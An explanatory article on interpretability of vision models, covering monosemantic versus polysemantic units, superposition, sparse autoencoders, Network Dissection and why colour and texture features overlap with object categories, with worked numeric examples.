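# Relative monosemanticity of visual features: why colour and texture features rarely have one clean meaning

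## What does it mean for a visual feature to have one meaning?

A vision model turns an image into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. They often start with a single unit, which is any one number inside the model or inside a tool attached to it. They run many photographs through the model, record how strongly the unit responds to each one, and look at the top-activating images, those with the strongest responses. A concept is a property that people can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "parrot". The unit counts as monosemantic if its top-activating images all share one concept, and polysemantic if they show several unrelated ones. Researchers would like to find a monosemantic unit for each feature, meaning each property of the input that the model represents.

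*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, that fires on a wide range of objects, from cellphones to rulers. Suppose another unit fires on a pumpkin, a traffic cone, a goldfish, a life jacket and a basketball. Most people would say this unit has one meaning, orange, and the phone-and-ruler unit has at least two. But someone sorting photographs by object would find five different objects in the orange set, and phones and rulers are both flat, straight-edged and small enough to hold. Whether either unit has one meaning depends on which properties count as meanings, so researchers have to decide that before they measure anything.

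### Patches, neurons and directions

The version of CLIP in that study is a vision transformer, a network that first divides an image into small squares, or patches. Each image is 336 pixels wide and each patch 14, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The model converts each patch into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers, and adds one extra vector, the classification token, which collects information about the whole image. Each layer then updates these vectors, partly by passing information between patches, so the vector for a patch of orange rind can come to encode that the rind belongs to a pumpkin. The vector at one position after one layer is an activation vector, and each number in it is a neuron of the original model.

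Studies differ in where they measure a feature's response. Pach and colleagues measure mostly at the classification token, which gives one response per photograph. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, record a response at every patch, average these to rank the photographs, and keep the map of where in each image the neuron fired. The map helps with colour features, because a single response per photograph cannot show whether the feature responded to an orange object or an orange background.

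An activation vector is a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each neuron, and the response along the direction is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A single neuron is a direction with all its weight on one axis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the axes are special only where the architecture makes them so, for instance by applying an activation function to each neuron separately. Nothing does this in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. One could rotate all its axes, adjust the weights to match, and the model would compute the same outputs. Pach and colleagues took their CLIP vectors from the residual stream and from the model's final projection, so a unit that mixes phones with rulers is roughly what one should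 expect there. It is weak evidence about how CLIP organises the two concepts.

The idea that features correspond to directions is the linear representation hypothesis. If a patch contains orange at strength 0.8 and stripes at strength 0.5, its activation vector should be close to 0.8 times the orange direction plus 0.5 times the stripe direction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the general case as

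x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation vector, b is a constant offset, each d is the direction of one feature, with length 1, and each f is the strength of that feature in the input. The route from pixels to feature strengths may be as complicated as it needs to be. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activation vector, has to be a sum. As evidence, Elhage and colleagues cite arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and neurons in the early image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves. They also offer an engineering reason: a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

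The stronger version of the hypothesis is that a model's whole computation consists of such features and that each has an interpretable meaning. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* explains that a large enough catalogue of features would then describe the model completely. The weaker hypothesis does not imply this, because an activation vector can be a sum of directions even if some of them match nothing that people have a word for.

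### Three features in two neurons

A layer would be easy to read if every feature had its own neuron, but models probably represent more features than they have neurons. Storing the extra features in overlapping directions is called superposition. A simple example has two neurons and three features: stripes, orange and fur. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, but they can be 120 degrees apart. Stripes could have the direction (0.87, 0.5), orange (−0.87, 0.5) and fur (0, −1). The model reads a feature back by taking a weighted sum of the two neurons' activations, with the feature's direction as the weights, and then applying ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Elhage and colleagues' toy model works this way, with an adjustable offset that is zero here.

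| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Stripes read back | Orange read back | Fur read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Orange | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stripes and orange | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the read-out is perfect. When two are present, each is read out at half strength. A tiger, which is striped, orange and furry, leaves both neurons at zero. Neuron 2 responds at 0.5 each to stripes and orange, so anyone who looked only at its top-activating images would find it polysemantic, even though the layer gives each feature its own direction.

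Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Real layers have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Sparsity is easier to assume for objects than for colour and texture. Most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, whereas nearly every patch has some colour and texture, even if a particular colour such as orange is rare.

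Researchers observe polysemanticity in a unit, and superposition is one explanation for it. The title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reflects this distinction. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a neuron that is polysemantic without any superposition. A model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each requiring a different prediction. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three options the rest of the time, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues had language models in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for an image classifier trained with cross-entropy,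 the standard loss.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If superposition is at work, looking for directions should be more fruitful than looking at neurons. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few active units chosen from a large set. Each unit of the SAE is a latent. The simplest design has two steps and a training loss:

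z = ReLU(E(v − b))

v̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here v is the activation vector. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b, multiplies the result by a matrix E, and sets negative values to zero. This gives z, a list with one activation for each latent, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix D, whose columns are the latents' directions, and adds b back to produce the reconstruction v̂. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between v and v̂. The second term is the sum of the latent activations, weighted by λ, so every active latent adds to the loss. Pach and colleagues mostly use a variant that replaces this penalty with a quota of 20 active latents. They give the SAE between 1 and 64 times as many latents as the layer has neurons.

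Neither term of the loss measures meaning. Training produces a latent for orange if that latent helps to reconstruct many vectors with few active latents, and it would also produce a latent for "orange things and rulers" if that helped as much. Researchers therefore have to check whether the latents are monosemantic.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a direction alone does not specify a concept. People interpret the set of inputs on which a latent fires, and that set depends on the offset and the activation function as well as the direction. Lowering the firing threshold while keeping a direction for orange fixed might expand the set from traffic cones to include brick walls and varnished wood.

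A concept can also correspond to a combination of latents. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on a vision model's representations of ten classes of photographs and looked for the tench, a freshwater fish. They scored each match with F1, which penalises both missed tench and wrongly included images and equals 1 for a perfect match. In one SAE, the best single latent scored 0.446, while requiring five particular latents to fire together scored 0.768. A latent that looks polysemantic on its own can still help identify a concept in combination with others.

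### Monosemanticity by degrees

In a toy network the experimenter chooses the features, so an exact measure is possible. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, switch on one feature at a time at full strength, record how a neuron responds, and compute

r = (strongest response to any one feature) ÷ (sum of the positive responses to all features)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator in case the neuron never fires. A neuron that responds at 0.9 to one feature, 0.2 to another and 0.1 to a third has r = 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75, so three quarters of its total response belongs to a single feature. A neuron that responds to one feature only has r = 1. In their networks, which have 512 features, a neuron that responds equally to everything has r = 1/512, or about 0.002.

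Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999, though they say the exact threshold is arbitrary. The choice makes little difference for most of their results, because a large group of neurons has an r of almost exactly 1, but it does affect some cases. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four features had neurons with r between 0.9 and 0.999, which would count as monosemantic under a cutoff of 0.9. Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks that reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate, so a network's performance is a poor guide to how cleanly its neurons divide up the features.

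The ratio is hard to apply to a real vision model because it requires a complete list of the model's features, which nobody has. It also treats all the features on the list as equally unrelated. A neuron that responds at 0.6 to pumpkins and 0.4 to carrots has the same r, 0.6, as one that responds at 0.6 to phones and 0.4 to rulers. The ratio also depends on how finely the list divides features. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which can be viewed as monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species. If the two responses are equal, r is 0.5 on a list with separate entries for cats and dogs, and 1 on a list where "mammal" is the only entry that fits.

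### What a comparison has to name

Comparisons between units are more informative than absolute verdicts, which shift easily. "Relative monosemanticity" is a convenient name for such comparisons, though not an established technical term. A unit is relatively monosemantic if it has a more unified meaning than a stated comparison unit, under a stated judge and a stated list of concepts, and readers need all three to check the claim.

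The comparison unit matters because some units are easy to beat. Pach and colleagues compare latents with the neurons of the CLIP layer that the SAE decomposes. Those neurons are mostly axes of the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect these axes to have clean meanings. A latent can therefore beat them without being very monosemantic, and it might look less impressive beside a neuron from a layer with an activation function.

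The judge may be a person, a formula or another AI model. Pach and colleagues showed people two grids of 16 top-activating images and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Because this question is comparative, it needs no cutoff. Their automatic alternative, the MonoSemanticity score, uses a separate vision model to measure how similar two images are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that the choice of vision model can inflate the score, because some models place all images close together even when the unit is no more coherent.

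Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a language model with vision, judge whether each neuron was monosemantic from its top 20 images and maps of where it fired. They told it to count a shared texture as one meaning, even if the objects differ and the texture has no easy name. The orange unit would count as monosemantic under these instructions, but not under instructions that require a single kind of object. They also varied the number of images from 2 to 50. With more images, GPT-5.4 labelled fewer neurons monosemantic, but the gap between neurons that recur across independently trained models and those that do not stayed about the same. This is good evidence for comparing groups of neurons rather than relying on the share labelled monosemantic, since that share depended on an incidental choice of how many images to show.

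One can also judge whether a unit has one meaning by its effects rather than by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a language-model neuron that is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". By this criterion, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases the paper sampled. The figure would need testing in vision models, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the criterion.

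Zhang and colleagues treat any set of inputs as a concept, including the set on which a unit fires. On this view, every unit has exactly one meaning, and polysemanticity is a mismatch between that meaning and the human vocabulary. A unit that responds to orange will therefore look polysemantic if the list of concepts contains only object categories, but not if it includes colours. The people in Pach and colleagues' study had no written list, so each of them decided privately whether a shared colour counted as "the same thing".

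### Mixtures and blends

A unit can fail to have one meaning in two ways. It can be a mixture, which fires on unrelated concepts and whose top-activating images fall into separate groups with nothing in between. Or it can be a blend, which fires on related concepts that merge gradually into one another. For example, a unit might fire on pumpkins, terracotta pots and rusty metal, with colour, material and object changing together from image to image.

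*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) introduces an index for detecting mixtures. The index multiplies three quantities: how cleanly a neuron's top images form clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how much the clusters differ in meaning, as measured by CLIP. A neuron whose images form neat clusters with nearly the same meaning therefore scores low. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Gupta and Kumar found neurons whose images split into coherent groups that people can name. A blend should also score low, so a low score does not prove that a neuron has one meaning.

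The best-known apparent mixture of meanings is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Bricken and colleagues use as their opening example of polysemanticity. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and others misread the evidence from this model. In the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he says the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures are really offshoots, which appear when a neuron that detects one concept expands during training to cover neighbouring ones. His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". When he trained smaller versions of an improved InceptionV1, he found neurons with coarser meanings,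 such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but none that combined unrelated things. He rates 99 to 100% of the neurons in the improved model's last layer as easily interpretable.

Other researchers are sceptical. The news report cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata himself writes that his figures for language models depend on what one views as "one thing" and on how far one looks into a neuron's weak responses. If any common shape, colour or texture can count as the meaning, nearly every set of 20 photographs will have one. A proposed meaning should therefore predict new cases. If the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape, other V-shaped objects should activate it, and cats and cars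 photographed from angles that hide the V should not. The phone-and-ruler unit can be tested in the same way, using straight edges.

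## Why do colour, texture, edge orientation and object category overlap?

A cat's face and a V shape can occupy the same pixels, so researchers can look at the same top-activating images and disagree about what a neuron detects. Most properties that people see in photographs raise the same problem. A patch of pumpkin rind may be orange, ribbed, crossed by a vertical edge where two ribs meet, and part of a pumpkin. All four descriptions can be true at once because colour, texture, edge orientation and object category are different attributes. An attribute is a family of alternative concepts that mostly exclude one another, so a patch that is orange all over is not also blue. Nearly every patch combines concepts from several attributes.

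The attributes also depend on different amounts of the image. A single pixel has a colour, but an edge requires a few neighbouring pixels, and a texture requires enough of them for a pattern to repeat. Identifying the object category may require most of the photograph, since a small orange square could come from a squash or a plastic bucket. The activation vector for that square can still encode all four attributes, so units that represent different attributes will often fire at the same position.

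### Joint presence, co-occurrence and dependence

Two concepts are jointly present when both apply to the same patch, as orange and ribbed do in the pumpkin rind. One photograph is enough to establish joint presence, but it is weak evidence of how the concepts relate in general, because almost any colour can appear on almost any object.

Orange and pumpkin co-occur frequently across a collection of images if they appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. This depends on the collection, so photographs of a Halloween market would give a different result from photographs of a farm that grows white pumpkins.

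Some of these concepts themselves depend on others. Stripes help to define a zebra, and a striped texture consists of parallel edges, so no choice of photographs would remove these links. The dependence can be one-way, since a typical zebra needs stripes but many striped things are not zebras.

These differences matter when researchers try to separate two concepts by editing an image. If they recolour a pumpkin blue, people will still call it a pumpkin, so a unit that stops firing was probably responding at least in part to colour. But if they erase a zebra's stripes, the animal looks like a horse, so a unit that stops firing could have been responding to stripes or to zebras.

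### How a pumpkin detector can pass for an orange detector

Frequent co-occurrence can influence which latents an SAE learns, but it causes problems even when a unit has one clean meaning. In an invented collection of 1,000 patches, 100 are orange and 70 show pumpkin, with 60 counted in both groups.

| | Pumpkin | Not pumpkin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not orange | 10 | 890 | 900 |
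| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

A perfect pumpkin detector fires on all 70 pumpkin patches, whatever their colour, and on nothing else. Suppose a researcher tests it as a detector of orange. Of the 70 patches on which it fires, 60 are orange, so its precision is 60/70, or 0.86. It finds 60 of the 100 orange patches, so its recall is 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 60 / (70 + 100) ≈ 0.71

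A unit that fired on 70 patches at random would fire on about seven orange ones and have an F1 of 0.08. The pumpkin detector scores far higher, close to the 0.768 that Zhang and colleagues obtained for the tench, even though colour plays no part in its definition. Looking at examples would do little to reveal this, because about 17 of every 20 patches on which it fires are orange.

F1 is symmetrical, so a perfect orange detector would also score 0.71 as a detector of pumpkin. The two detectors agree on 950 of the 1,000 patches, since both fire on the 60 orange pumpkins and neither fires on the 890 patches that are neither orange nor pumpkin. They differ only on the remaining 50, where the pumpkin detector fires on the 10 pumpkins of other colours and the orange detector fires on the 40 other orange things. The more strongly two concepts co-occur, the fewer patches a collection contains that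 show only one of them, and researchers may have to search for such patches or make them.

The score also depends on the collection. If white pumpkins replaced 50 of the 60 orange ones, the detector's F1 for orange would fall to 2 × 10 / (70 + 50), or 0.17, even though the detector would be the same.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced perhaps the first automated method for naming individual neurons in vision models. Its dataset, Broden, combines several labelled image collections and covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden has no labels for edge orientation.

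The method applies to convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, so that each neuron produces a map of responses. For each neuron, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. They enlarged the neuron's maps to the size of the images and kept the pixels above that level as the neuron's mask. They then compared the mask with the pixels that carry each label, using intersection over union (IoU):

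IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the labelled area) ÷ (pixels in at least one of them)

Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. If a neuron passed for several concepts, they kept only the highest-scoring one, so the final counts don't show any overlap between attributes.

The IoU threshold of 0.04 is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.08. The invented pumpkin detector has an IoU of 60/110, or 0.55, for orange. If the list of concepts included orange but not pumpkin, the method would label this detector "orange", with a score far above the threshold. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden, but the example shows that it may also score well for the wrong concept. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable, which is better evidence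 for the comparisons between networks than for any single label.

For common colours, the same threshold can be too strict. A neuron's mask covers only about 0.5% of positions. If grey filled 20% of all pixels, a neuron that fired on nothing but grey would have an IoU of at most 0.5/20, or 0.025, and would fail. No neuron can meet the threshold for a colour that fills more than about an eighth of the pixels, so the method may miss some colour detectors.

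Broden cannot show how often a given texture and object occur together, because its texture labels come from a separate collection of texture images and its object labels come from other photographs. Each texture label applies to a whole image, and a zebra in one of the object photographs has no "striped" label. Bau and colleagues calculate each score only on images with labels for the relevant attribute, so the missing labels do not lower a neuron's score.

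Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, their longer account of the method, includes a table that breaks down the network's neurons. People described each neuron after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other people judged whether the description was valid. The table includes only neurons with validated descriptions.

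| Layer | Neurons included | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colour and texture account for 55 of the 57 neurons in the first layer and 35 of the 194 in the fifth, where objects dominate. Raters found the automatic labels less convincing than the human descriptions, especially in the early layers. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human descriptions, compared with 71% and 91% in the fifth.

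Some disagreements came from overlapping attributes. The algorithm labelled one neuron in the fourth layer "crosswalk", while a person described it as "horizontal lines". It labelled another neuron "chequered", while people chose "windows". A crosswalk consists of parallel lines, and rows of windows often form a chequered pattern, so both descriptions could fit every image the raters saw. The algorithm could not have labelled the first neuron "horizontal lines", because Broden has no labels for edge orientation.

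Bau and colleagues also tested whether the neurons' own axes matter by randomly rotating the axes of AlexNet's fifth layer without changing the network's outputs. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This fits Elhage and colleagues' argument about when axes are special, because AlexNet applies an activation function to each neuron separately. The training task mattered too. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as an input.

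A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), applied a similar method to VGG-16, a deeper network for recognising scenes, and found most of the object detectors in its last convolutional layers. One neuron appeared to detect aeroplanes, although the training data had no object labels. It also responded much more strongly to aeroplanes than to other objects in photographs not used in training, which is better evidence than a high overlap score alone.

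### What has replaced it

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes several later methods that extend the fixed list of labelled concepts or do without it. Compositional Explanations still uses labelled data but searches for logical combinations, such as "cat OR dog", to describe polysemantic neurons. Another method gets its pixel labels from a segmentation model, which divides an image into regions and names them. CLIP-Dissect and FALCON use models such as CLIP to match images with words, so they need no labelled concepts. MILAN trains a small generative network to describe a neuron's top-activating inputs. MAIA gives a language model tools to inspect those inputs, edit images and generate new ones. Editing is particularly useful for overlapping attributes, because MAIA can create images that a photograph collection lacks, such as one of a blue pumpkin.

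A larger vocabulary does not always give better labels. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on ResNet-50, using 100 random resamples of the data. CLIP-Dissect produced more diverse concepts, including some that Network Dissection missed, but it also produced abstract labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Network Dissection's labels were more concrete and more stable across samples, possibly because Network Dissection uses the location of each response. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues more broadly that a fluent description of a neuron does not establish that the neuron encodes the concept described.

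### Visual and semantic content across 162 models

These methods name one unit in one model at a time. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, looked instead for properties that many models share. They ran 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, through 162 vision models and recorded the activation vectors in the layer just before the output. For each model, they built a table S of the similarities between all pairs of photographs and approximated it as

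S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a "dimension", and photographs with high weights on the same dimension are ones that the model represents as similar. A dimension is therefore neither a neuron nor a latent, and Mahner and colleagues note that their method cannot recover features stored in superposition. Across all the models they obtained 8,100 dimensions, and they gave each one a universality score according to how closely it matched its counterparts in the other models.

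They then chose 1,059 representative dimensions for people to label. For each dimension, participants saw the 64 photographs with the highest weights, with at most one per kind of object. Participants chose "semantic" if the photographs shared an object category or concept, "visual" if they shared a property such as colour, texture or shape without a clear concept, "both", or "neither". The final label was the majority choice among participants who passed an attention check.

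Raters labelled only 19% of the dimensions "semantic", but the shares varied with universality. They labelled 78% of the least universal dimensions "neither", compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% were "semantic" or "both", which leaves about 16% for "visual". The visual share stayed roughly constant across the range. Mahner and colleagues repeated the experiment on earlier layers. A tenth of the way through the models, raters labelled just 3% of dimensions "semantic" and 14% "both", a pattern broadly similar to AlexNet's.

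Overlap is easiest to see in the "both" group. One of its dimensions contains close-up photographs of trees, flowers, fruit and other plants, most of them green, and all ten raters labelled it "both". We cannot tell from the photographs alone whether the model groups them as plants or as green things. Raters agreed least about the "both" group as a whole. When Mahner and colleagues split the raters of each dimension into random halves, the two halves reached the same majority label 35% of the time for a typical "both" dimension, compared with 77% for a typical "neither" dimension. When the majority label was "both", the raters who disagreed chose "semantic" and "visual" almost equally often.

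The choice of photographs may also have affected the labels. The grid for a dimension specific to pumpkins would show one pumpkin and 63 other objects, perhaps other vegetables or orange things, so raters could recognise only a broader category or a colour.

Mahner and colleagues checked the labels against measures that involve no human judgement. They predicted each dimension's weights from the meaning of the object categories, using vectors from the language model BERT and distances in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. Separately, they predicted the weights from 18 image statistics, including brightness, edges and colour, and from the first layer of an untrained network. They then used AUC to measure how well prediction accuracy distinguished dimensions with a given label from those without it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dimension with the label is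 predicted more accurately than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Basis of prediction | AUC for "semantic" or "both" | AUC for "visual" or "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Category meaning | 0.79 (BERT), 0.82 (WordNet) | 0.49–0.51 |
| Visual properties | 0.45 | 0.73 (image statistics), 0.75 (untrained layer) |

Among the dimensions that raters had labelled purely semantic or purely visual, the difference between the two kinds of prediction distinguished the two labels with an AUC of 0.90. Visual and semantic content can therefore be distinguished statistically over many dimensions, even though individual dimensions remain ambiguous. However, the visual predictors were simple and would probably miss a complex texture, so some "semantic" dimensions may depend on visual properties that the predictors did not capture, especially since vision models tend to rely on texture more than people do.

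Co-occurrence also complicates another of the study's measures, category consistency. This is the share of the variation in a dimension's weights that lies between kinds of object rather than between photographs of the same kind. Mahner and colleagues found that it rises with universality, with a correlation of 0.63, and they interpret a high value as grouping by category. But a pure colour dimension can also have a high value. In another invented case, a dimension has a weight of 1 for orange photographs and 0 for all others, and the collection contains 12 orange carrots and 12 mugs, two of them orange. The squared variation between carrots and mugs is 4.17 out of a total of 5.83, so category consistency is 0.71. The effect should be weaker across all 1,854 kinds of object, because most have no typical colour, but it could matter for dimensions that consist mainly of fruit, vegetables or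 plants.

### A comparison with visual cortex

Neurons in the brain offer a comparison, though they cannot settle how vision models work. Textbooks long held that separate neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing, handle colour and shape. To test this, Garg, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Color and orientation are jointly coded and spatially organized*, recorded from thousands of V1 neurons in macaques as the animals watched moving lines in 12 colours and at various angles (Sanders, *Vision cells can pull double duty in the brain*). A dissertation on this work, *Representation and Spatial Organization of Color and Orientation*, reports that 19.1% of the neurons responded more than twice as strongly to coloured patterns as to colourless ones. Most of these, 11.6% of all the neurons, were also strongly selective for orientation, while the other 7.5% were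 poorly tuned to it. The Salk Institute's *Deciphering how the brain encodes color and shape* (2019) describes a continuum from neurons that respond to only one of the two properties to neurons that respond to particular combinations. However, Chatterjee, Ohki and Reid (2021), in *Chromatic micromaps in primary visual cortex*, found evidence of more specialised organisation, with V1 neurons responsive to uniform colour forming distinct clusters. Garg and colleagues presented many combinations of colour and orientation, so the joint preferences they found are unlikely to result from certain colours and angles happening to appear together in the test. A neuron that responds only to orange vertical lines would look polysemantic if "orange" and "vertical" were listed as separate features.

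## What does a feature that fires on orange regions stand for?

Garg and colleagues could study colour and orientation together because they chose what the monkeys saw. Researchers who study a vision model usually start with photographs that nobody designed for the study. Suppose they find an SAE latent in CLIP whose top-activating images show pumpkins, foxes, sunsets and traffic cones. More than one interpretation fits these images, though "orange" is the obvious label.

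The latent might respond to a range of hue wherever it occurs. It might respond to warm light, which colours sunsets and could also have lit the foxes and pumpkins. It might respond to a class of things that are typically orange, in which case a fox should activate it even in a black-and-white photograph. Or it might require an orange area of a certain size or position, such as a large one near the centre of the image. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), which trained SAEs on six layers of a CLIP vision transformer, makes position a realistic candidate. It reports that early-layer latents capture position as well as colour, while later-layer latents capture objects and scenes.

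More top-activating images would probably not settle the matter, because the strongest responses tend to come from images that contain everything the latent responds to. If colour and object both contribute, orange pumpkins will rank first, and grey pumpkins and orange towels will rank too low for anyone to see them. Researchers need images on which the readings disagree:

| Test image | Range of hue | Warm light | Typically orange things | Large central orange area |
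|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange towel filling the frame, white light | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Small orange button in a corner, white light | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Green lawn in evening sun | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Black-and-white photograph of a fox | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this kind of check to a CLIP latent that seems to stand for Brazil. The latent fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach. It does not fire on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, which counts against "South America" as a label. The pavement is black and white, so "green and yellow" is also an unlikely label, although the Argentinian flag could not rule it out.

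### Weak and middling activations

Weaker responses can also help separate the readings. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) ranked the 400 images that most activated each of a sample of neurons in VGG-M, a convolutional network. Some neurons responded strongly to nearly all 400, others only to the first few. If the images that activate the orange latent at half its maximum strength show peaches, bricks and rust, hue is the better explanation. If they show wolves and green squashes, the latent probably responds to kinds of object. If they show the same traffic cones from further away, the size of the orange area probably matters.

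This approach assumes that the strength of a response carries information about the concept. *ConceptScope* (2025) provides some support for this, obtaining an average F1 of 0.72 when it used latent activations as confidence scores for whether labelled attributes were present. It also reports that activation strength correlates closely with how well CLIP matches an image to a class name. The correlation is weaker evidence, because it uses CLIP's own matching score to measure how strongly the concept is present. An activation of half the maximum could still mean that half the image is orange, that all of it is pale orange, or that the image contains something a bit like a pumpkin.

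### A recolouring test

Editing images allows researchers to change one property at a time. Suppose they photograph an orange pumpkin and a piece of cloth in the same orange, make a grey version of each photograph, and record the latent's response to all four. The responses here are invented:

| | Orange | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Pumpkin | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cloth | 0.6 | 0 |

The colour effect is the average response to the orange images minus the average response to the grey ones. The object effect compares pumpkin with cloth in the same way. The interaction is the difference that colour makes to the pumpkin minus the difference it makes to the cloth:

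colour effect = (0.9 + 0.6)/2 − (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.6

object effect = (0.9 + 0.3)/2 − (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3

interaction = (0.9 − 0.3) − (0.6 − 0) = 0

Orange adds 0.6 to the latent's response whatever the object, and a pumpkin adds 0.3 whatever its colour. The latent is therefore mainly a colour feature, but the label "orange" doesn't explain a third of its response to an orange pumpkin.

A large interaction would mean that the effect of colour depends on the object. If the latent responded at 0.9 to the orange pumpkin and at 0 to the other three images, the interaction would be 0.9. The colour and object effects would be equal, at 0.45 each, but neither orange nor a pumpkin alone would activate the latent, so the right label would be "orange pumpkin". If the latent responded at 0 to the grey cloth and at 0.9 to the other three images, the interaction would be −0.9, and the right label would be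 "orange or pumpkin".

The latent's activation function can also create an interaction. Suppose orange contributes 0.6 and a pumpkin 0.3, as before, but the latent subtracts 0.5 and then applies ReLU. Its responses are now 0.4 to the orange pumpkin, 0.1 to the orange cloth and 0 to both grey objects, so the interaction is 0.3 even though the two contributions are added before ReLU. The value before ReLU is therefore worth recording too, even in the first example, where the 0 for grey cloth could have been negative before ReLU.

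A common shortcut uses only the images that already activate the unit. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) gives the formula for this colour selectivity index:

α = 1 − (total response to grey versions) ÷ (total response to colour originals)

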